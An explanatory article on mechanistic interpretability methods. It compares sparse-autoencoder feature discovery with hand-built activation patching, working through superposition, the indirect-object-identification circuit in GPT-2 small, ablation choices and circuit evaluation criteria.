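# Automated feature discovery and manual activation patching in mechanistic interpretability: what each reveals and misses

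## What the two methods look for

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Their two main methods for language models are activation patching and automated feature discovery. In activation patching, a researcher picks one behaviour, writes pairs of prompts that differ in a way relevant to it, and copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see which ones change the answer. In automated feature discovery, an algorithm, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns a long list of recurring patterns in the model's internal values on a large body of ordinary text, without anyone choosing a behaviour beforehand.

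### Inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps between the input tokens and the logits in a form that makes them easier to take apart.

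The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). With $a^{(i)}$ for the attention output of layer $i$ and $m^{(i)}$ for its MLP output,

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

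The residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one token position to another. In each head, every position has a query vector and a key vector, and the match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets a weight $A_{ij}$. The head computes the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ of the value vectors $v_j = W_V x_j$ at positions up to $i$, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. Heads in the same layer work independently.

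The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's dimensions. The numbers that the nonlinear function outputs are the neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a stream of 768 dimensions. Heads, MLP layers and neurons are components, meaning parts that the architecture provides. An activation is the vector that a part of the model computes on a given input.

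### A sentence with two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). An obvious solution is to list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output what remains. Examples are also easy to generate in bulk, which Wang and colleagues did by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

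They measured success by the logit difference at the final position:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

Softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, so $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean $\Delta$ was 3.56, and at that value the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

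But the mean probability of the correct name was only 49%. About half of the probability went to tokens that are neither name, which the logit difference ignores. An intervention that lowered both names' logits equally would leave $\Delta$ unchanged, even if the model stopped predicting names. $\Delta$ is therefore useful for isolating the choice between the two names, but not for measuring whether the model predicts a name at all. Wang and colleagues traced the choice between the names to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

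### Why neurons are poor units

Neurons are the obvious candidates for the units of an explanation because the architecture already supplies them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found many that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the images that excite it most contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately.

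The problem appears to be worse in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens or proper names, depending on context. In 2020, Geva and colleagues counted 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model, according to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

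Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation and built a network small enough to test it on. They assumed that a model represents features as directions in activation space. If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

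The toy network has to squeeze five features into two numbers and get them back out:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) spells out the assumptions behind it: the concepts occur rarely, outnumber the neurons, and differ in importance. When all five features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

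The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Its five directions have length one and are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, projecting onto each direction gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, the projections are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 2 is left, so the output is wrong. If each feature is present in one input out of ten, independently of the others, this particular pair occurs in one input out of a hundred, so the error has little effect on the network's average performance.

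Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. A neuron can be polysemantic because the feature directions do not line up with the neurons, even if there are few features. Superposition means that there are more features than dimensions, and it can occur where there are no neurons, as in the residual stream. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would produce an identical model. Many neurons also share the stream. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

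If this picture is right, the method has to find directions, and there are too many to guess. The sparsity that makes the packing possible also offers a way to undo it, because a vector can often be recovered from a lower-dimensional projection if most of its entries are known to be zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and whether a latent corresponds to a feature has to be tested. Testing this is awkward, partly because "feature" has no firm definition. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with one that treats a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular, and they thought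 it very unclear how much of the toy result carries over to real networks.

Recent work has weakened the case against neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after the second matrix, instead of the neurons. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using only four simple sentence templates. Circuits of neurons were one-hundredth the size of circuits of MLP outputs. With a better way of scoring importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which made them comparable to SAE latents.

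In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) search the same model more broadly, using ten million prompts to find groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changes the model's predictions drastically (a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means identical distributions). Deleting all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that matter on a large share of all prompts, changes the predictions very little (0.053). However, such a group could account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts. Small groups of neurons are therefore good units for some computations, but nobody has yet shown that they are for most prompts.

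### Observing an activation and altering it

A claim about any of these units can rest on observational evidence, which shows what an activation correlates with, or on interventional evidence, which shows what changes when someone alters the activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take this distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate it with refusals. If an activation predicts whether a chat model will refuse a request, that supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since something earlier in the model might drive both. If overwriting the activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect on the prompts tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism.

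Joshi and colleagues classify sparse autoencoders as observational, along with the descriptions that language models write for the autoencoders' latents. They classify circuit discovery as interventional. This fairly describes what each method yields by default, but a researcher can also alter a latent once the autoencoder is trained.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, made early use of activation patching on a language model, though not under that name. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find out which parts of the model carry this effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set a single neuron or attention head to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and measured how much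 the ratio changed. They preferred this method to probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from activations, because a representation may contain information by coincidence without the model using it.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, constructed a case where this happens. They trained small transformers to find a digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, namely the digit at position $D$:

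$$y = \lfloor N / B^D \rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. The formula suggests that the model works in stages (raise to a power, divide, round down, take the remainder), and linear probes seemed to confirm this. At the token that holds $D$, they could decode the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But probes also decoded the intermediate quantities quite well from untrained networks, which was a reason to doubt this evidence. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions receive from that token with the corresponding values from a different prompt, the donor. If the quotient travelled along this route, a donor with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer, but neither ever did. A donor with a different $D$ changed the answer to the donor prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient was present at that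 token, but only $D$ had any effect along the route from there to the output.

A similar gap may exist on the IOI task. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and found latents that respond strongly to particular names. Removing one of them lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, but the model was still correct on 98% of prompts after fifteen were removed at once. The evidence is tentative because this is a single-author preprint whose experiments took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor.

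### What the researcher supplies

Both methods go back to the claim by Olah and colleagues in 2020 that features are the basic units of neural networks and that the weights between them form readable circuits. They worked on vision models and studied neurons one by one. In the same year, Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis, which separates the direct and indirect effects of an intervention such as a drug, to the neurons and attention heads of GPT-2. Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2022 by using interventions to find a circuit. Its nodes were attention heads rather than features, so it was coarser than the circuits Olah and colleagues described. The dictionary papers of 2023, by Bricken and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, returned to features and used an algorithm to find them. According to Munigety, the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues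 learned from a one-layer transformer contained latents that each matched a recognisable concept.

In manual patching, a person chooses the behaviour, the contrast and the places to look. For IOI, the behaviour is choosing between two names, the contrast is a second sentence with other names in it, and the places are a list of heads and token positions. The experiment then gives the change in $\Delta$ for each place. It cannot find a behaviour that nobody thought of. Shilov and colleagues object that work on hand-picked prompts implicitly assumes that a model's computations follow human task categories. Their own search found, for instance, two neurons that apparently serve to make the word "fraction" less likely, which someone writing prompts by hand would be unlikely to look for.

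In feature discovery, the algorithm supplies the units, but a researcher must still work out what they mean and do. Reading the texts on which a latent is active lets the researcher guess its meaning, which is observational evidence. Finding out what the latent does requires altering it and measuring the effect. As in activation patching, this takes a chosen behaviour and usually a contrasting prompt, but there are many more candidates to test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 234 attention heads and whole MLP layers in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Roughly 10,700 to 31,100 latents differ in activation between a prompt and its contrasting version, and any of them might contribute to the difference in the answer.

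## Finding a circuit by hand with activation patching

Activation patching needs a behaviour that the model performs reliably and two prompts on which it behaves differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations on this prompt depend on the landmark, the language and the sentence being about a place. Patching finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark if the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", and the parts that deal with the language if it is "Il Colosseo è dentro". A part that behaves the same way on both prompts does not show up, even if the model needs it for the answer.

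The IOI sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can be altered in several ways for comparison. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and also changes the right answer's position in the sentence. Swapping the two names throughout also makes "John" the right answer, but the right answer stays in the same position. Patching a component that tracks only this position will therefore have an effect with the first change but not with the second. Using three different names removes the repetition, so the sentence no longer has a single right answer.

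The researcher also has to choose a metric. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference $\Delta$ most, because each component adds its output to the residual stream and the logits are almost a linear function of the stream (not exactly, because a normalisation step before the unembedding rescales it). A component that adds 2 to one token's logit can raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the other logits. They advise patching the whole residual stream at each layer and token position first, then single heads and MLPs, and only then testing the connections between them.

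### The patch effect

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the measurement as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes the contrasting prompt. In the patched run, it processes the contrasting prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored value from the clean run. The normalised patch effect is

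$$e = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in all three runs, even though "John" is the right answer to the corrupted prompt. Suppose $\Delta$ is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. If patching one head raises $\Delta$ from −3.5 to −2.1, the effect is 1.4 / 7 = 0.2, so patching this head alone restores a fifth of the difference. An effect of 1 would mean the patch fully restores the clean value of $\Delta$. If the patch lowers $\Delta$ to −4.2, the effect is −0.1, and the head's clean activation pushes the model away from "Mary". Repeating the patched run for every head in GPT-2 small gives a table of 144 effects.

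### Noising and denoising

Denoising, the method used above, copies clean activations into the corrupted run and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour breaks without the clean ones. Heimersheim and Nanda use a pair of logic gates to show that the two methods can find different components.

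Suppose that components A and B feed into C, which determines the output, and that A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If C is an AND gate, denoising A alone leaves B at 0, so C stays at 0 and A appears irrelevant. Noising A alone sets C to 0, which reveals that A matters. If C is an OR gate, denoising A alone restores C, but noising A alone has no effect because B is still 1. Patching one component at a time therefore misses A and B in an AND gate when denoising, and in an OR gate when noising. In transformers, a later head that depends on an earlier one resembles an AND gate, and two redundant heads resemble an OR gate.

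Denoising can also succeed without finding the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the model computed the neuron's clean value from a clean head and clean embeddings. Denoising the head alone does not restore it, since "Peace" is still missing. So a successful denoising experiment identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which all the relevant information passes. Noising would find the head, the neuron and both embeddings.

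### Ways to ablate

Ablation overwrites an activation in order to remove the information it carries. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several replacement values. With $A(x)$ for a component's activation on prompt $x$, and $D$ for the collection of task prompts, they are:

| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$, the average over task prompts |
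| Resample | $A(X')$ for a random task prompt $X'$ |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a contrasting version of $x$ |
| Counterfactual mean | The average of $A$ over contrasting prompts |
| Optimal | The constant $a^*$ that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones |

The names vary between papers. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for noising with a contrasting prompt, which in this table is counterfactual ablation.

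An ablation can damage the model's predictions by deleting information that later layers need, and also by inserting misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later layers may process the altered activation as if it came from a different prompt, or they may receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how important the component is. To estimate how much damage comes from each source, Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs one at a time on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

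Optimal ablation does the least damage by construction. Like the replacement values in the other three methods, its constant $a^*$ carries no information about the prompt, so the extra damage from those methods must come from spoofing. A component can therefore appear important under zero ablation mainly because the zero disrupts later layers. Counterfactual ablation came much closer to the optimal value (a ratio of 88.9%), but its contrasting prompt shares most of its words with the original, so it may preserve some useful information.

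Wang and colleagues used counterfactual mean ablation for their IOI circuit, after finding that zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged each head's activation over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". An average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, since every IOI sentence repeats a name. They also took each average within a single template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. The ablated heads could still contribute information that a name should come next, but not which name.

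### Tracing the circuit back from the logits

Overwriting a head's output changes the input to every later layer. If the answer changes, the head may have acted on the logits directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these cases. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, which can be the logits or the queries, keys or values of another head:

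1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name version, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender set to its three-name value and every other head held at its IOI value. Recompute the MLPs, and store the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, set the receiver to this stored value, and compute everything after it normally.

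The sender's influence can reach the receiver through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through a third head. Wang and colleagues averaged the resulting change in $\Delta$ over more than 200 pairs of sentences to measure how much this route matters.

Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and patched every head at the final position. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered $\Delta$ sharply. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.) This showed that the heads mattered but not what they did, so the researchers looked at where the heads attend. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more they attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

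To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens by logit in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore called the three heads name movers.

Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the opposite effect and raised $\Delta$. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculated that this might help the model to hedge. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific explanation. If earlier layers predict a token that appears in the preceding text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes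 "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on web text, where it improves the model's predictions. On IOI sentences, the name that earlier heads are copying is the right answer, so the same mechanism lowers the right answer's logit.

Path patching was important for finding the name movers. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the circuit by patching each head's whole output, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", they detected only one of the three name movers.

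Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head's behaviour depends on its queries, keys and values. They set aside the values, which the name movers seemed simply to copy, and the keys at "Mary", which comes too early in the sentence for its position to contain much information about the task. This left the queries at the final position. Path patching to the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called these four the S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.

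Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver and found four heads that are active at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from there to the first "John", and they called these duplicate token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". This is the pattern of an induction head, a type already known from other work. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence. A previous token head records at "went" that the word before it was "John". When "John" appears again, the induction head uses this record to attend to "went" and makes the model more likely to predict "went" again. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as information about the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

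| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Passes on that "John" is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Same as duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final token | second "John" | Turns the name movers' queries away from "John" |
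| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final token | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final token | varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

A further search, with the S-inhibition heads' keys as the receiver, found heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Their attention patterns are less clear than the table suggests. Each head belongs to the circuit only at the position listed, so the 26 heads make up 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

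*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeats these steps in a deeper model and finds the same kinds of heads: movers, inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues also found a small set of heads that affected the logits directly. Some of these heads did not attend to the two names, so the behaviour may be more complex in that model.

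### Token signal and position signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on which name to avoid or which place in the sentence to avoid. The name and the place always go together in an IOI sentence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which the repeated name, the place of its first occurrence or both were different. The sentences below illustrate the six combinations.

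| Source of the S-inhibition heads' outputs | Repeated name | Place of its first occurrence | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … John" | original | original | 3.55 |
| "Anna and Paul … Paul" | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| "John and Mary … Mary" | the other name | original | 1.77 |
| "John and Mary … John" | original | the other place | −0.99 |
| "Paul and Anna … Paul" | unrelated | the other place | −1.96 |
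| "Mary and John … Mary" | the other name | the other place | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, but the place matters more. If the place is the original one, the model still prefers "Mary" even when the name is wrong. If the place is wrong, the model prefers "John" even when the name is right. Wang and colleagues summarised the results as

$$\Delta \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}},$$

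where $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original place and −1 for the other place, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The average error is 7% of the original $\Delta$. The last row of the table is also notable because changing the output of only four heads almost exactly reversed the model's preference.

The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position lowered $\Delta$ at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. It was less certain exactly what the signal encodes. When Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moved both occurrences of "John"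 by the same amount, $\Delta$ hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). This suggests that the signal depends on the distance between the two occurrences rather than on their absolute positions.

### Backup name movers

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, $\Delta$ fell by only 5%, even though these heads had appeared to be mainly responsible for writing the answer. They repeated the path patching to the logits with the name movers ablated and found that other heads were writing the answer in their place.

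They selected the eight heads with the largest effect that did not already belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. The cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the heads resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". The name movers and their backups work roughly like the OR gate above, so noising the name movers alone makes them look almost irrelevant, although they have the largest positive effect on the answer in a normal run.

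The negative name movers also contribute to the compensation. Once the name movers stop writing "Mary", a copy-suppressing head has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues estimated that heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the compensation, and found that the backup heads use a different mechanism. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation results from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McDougall and colleagues also found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so if copy suppression is part of the compensation, dropout cannot be the whole explanation. This kind of compensation, called self-repair, also occurs in other models and generally complicates ablation experiments.

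### Testing the circuit

Finding heads one after another does not show that together they explain the behaviour, so Wang and colleagues defined three criteria to test this. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit without a set of heads $K$. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when every head outside $C$ is ablated.

A circuit is *faithful* if it performs about as well as the full model, so that

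$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the IOI circuit, this difference is 0.46. As $F(M)$ is 3.56, the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference.

Faithfulness cannot reveal whether anything is missing. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them, either one will be perfectly faithful. A circuit is *complete* if it continues to match the model when the same heads are missing from both. Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch by an incompleteness score,

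$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

which has to stay low whichever of the circuit's heads $K$ contains. In the example with two identical circuits, let $C$ be one of them and $K$ all of its heads. Removing $K$ leaves $C$ empty, but the full model still performs the task with the other circuit, so the score is large.

The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the scores were low. They then used a greedy search, which builds $K$ one head at a time, each time adding the head from a random sample that increases the score most. This found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. One consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Such mixtures of classes gave little indication of what the circuit lacked.

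A circuit is *minimal* if it has no superfluous heads. For every head $v$ in $C$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ allows for redundancy, since a head may matter only when similar heads are missing. For example, without the other three S-inhibition heads, the circuit has a logit difference of 0.92. Removing 7.9 as well lowers it to 0.24, so the score is 0.68, or 19% of the model's logit difference. All 26 heads scored at least 1%, but some only just. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 each changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the removal of all the name movers and negative name movers.

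Some of the three criteria are harder to meet than others. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one, which left out the backup and negative name movers, the two less clear induction heads and the less clear duplicate token head. The simpler circuit had half as many heads, but its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. It was less complete than the full circuit when they removed random subsets of heads or whole classes of heads. When they chose the heads to remove by greedy search, both circuits had similarly high incompleteness scores.

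Path patching can also test a complete hypothesis about which routes matter. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, divide all the paths under study into important and unimportant ones, feed a different input into the unimportant paths, and calculate

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average effect of altering the unimportant paths}}{\text{average effect of altering all the paths}}.$$

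They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model. The standard account, in which a previous token head supplies the keys and the tokens themselves supply the queries and values, explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Including more first-layer heads, which process the same few tokens, raised this to 48.6%. So an account can include the right heads and still leave about half of their effect unexplained.

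Wang and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit on sentences unlike those they had used to find it. Because the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they predicted that repeating both names would confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

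*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuit performs much better than the full model when both names occur twice. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". The circuit keeps the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", so head 8.6 attends mainly to the name the model should avoid predicting. The circuit gets the right answer because it omits a part of the model that causes mistakes on these prompts.

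A similar discrepancy exists on ordinary IOI sentences. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the circuit on 26,000 sentences, 225 of which GPT-2 small got wrong. The circuit produced the same name as the model in 99.3% of the cases the model got right, but in only 14.2% of those it got wrong. Because the model makes so few errors, this mismatch barely affects an average like $F(C)$. Adding heads at 63 more positions raised agreement on the errors to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers only to 98.9%.

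Zhang, Geng and colleagues examined the 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced. In 107 of them, giving the added heads information about the word "snack" instead of the object in the sentence restored the right answer. The object being given therefore influenced the choice of name, although it plays no part in the original account's algorithm, which finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. In 35 cases, changing the name movers' keys at the indirect object was enough to reproduce the error, so the keys that Wang and colleagues had set aside sometimes matter.

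### Connections between heads and the missing MLPs

The IOI study's main contribution is its account of how the heads are connected. Even if a list of features included one for a repeated name and one for its position, the list alone would not show that induction heads write the position at the second "John", that S-inhibition heads carry it to the final token through their values, or that it then acts on the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues found these connections by testing specific routes between components. They also found that part of what the heads pass on is the name's position instead of the name itself, which they had not assumed when they chose the task.

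The account covers only attention heads, however. Wang and colleagues focused on them because the task requires moving information between tokens, which MLPs cannot do. They left all the MLPs running whenever they tested the circuit, so its 87% includes the MLPs' contribution, which is considerable. Ablating the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the other eleven has little effect, but ablating all eleven together lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, but the study does not explain what they compute.

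## How a patching result can mislead

### Corruption, metric and ablation

Two researchers can patch the same model on the same task and locate the behaviour in different places because they corrupted the prompt differently. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the prompt either by replacing the landmark with another, such as the Colosseum, or by adding strong random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's tokens, as Meng and colleagues did in a well-known 2022 study of where GPT models store facts. They then restored the clean activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at the landmark's last token. The patch effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, which would suggest that the model retrieves the fact there, but it hardly peaked when they replaced the landmark. Depending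 on how many layers they restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a different landmark.

On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, another open model, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda distrust noise mainly because it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. On clean IOI sentences, the name movers attend mainly to "Mary". When the second "John" becomes "Mary", they attend to "John" instead, which is normal because "John" is now the name that appears only once. When the second "John" receives noise, their attention is split between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovers only 0.49 of the logit difference after noise, compared with 1.04 after the name change. Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate token head that normally helps, appear to harm the model's performance. Zhang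 and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens wherever a similar phrase with the same number of tokens exists.

Using probability as the metric can hide a component. Negative name movers make "Mary" less likely, so restoring one in the corrupted run should lower the probability of "Mary". But this probability is only 0.03 after the change of name, so no patch can lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detection was about −0.027, so they missed head 11.10, which had an effect of −0.022. When they used three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" was 0.0005 before any patch, and they detected neither of the two negative name movers. The logit difference has no such floor, and with it they detected both heads in both experiments.

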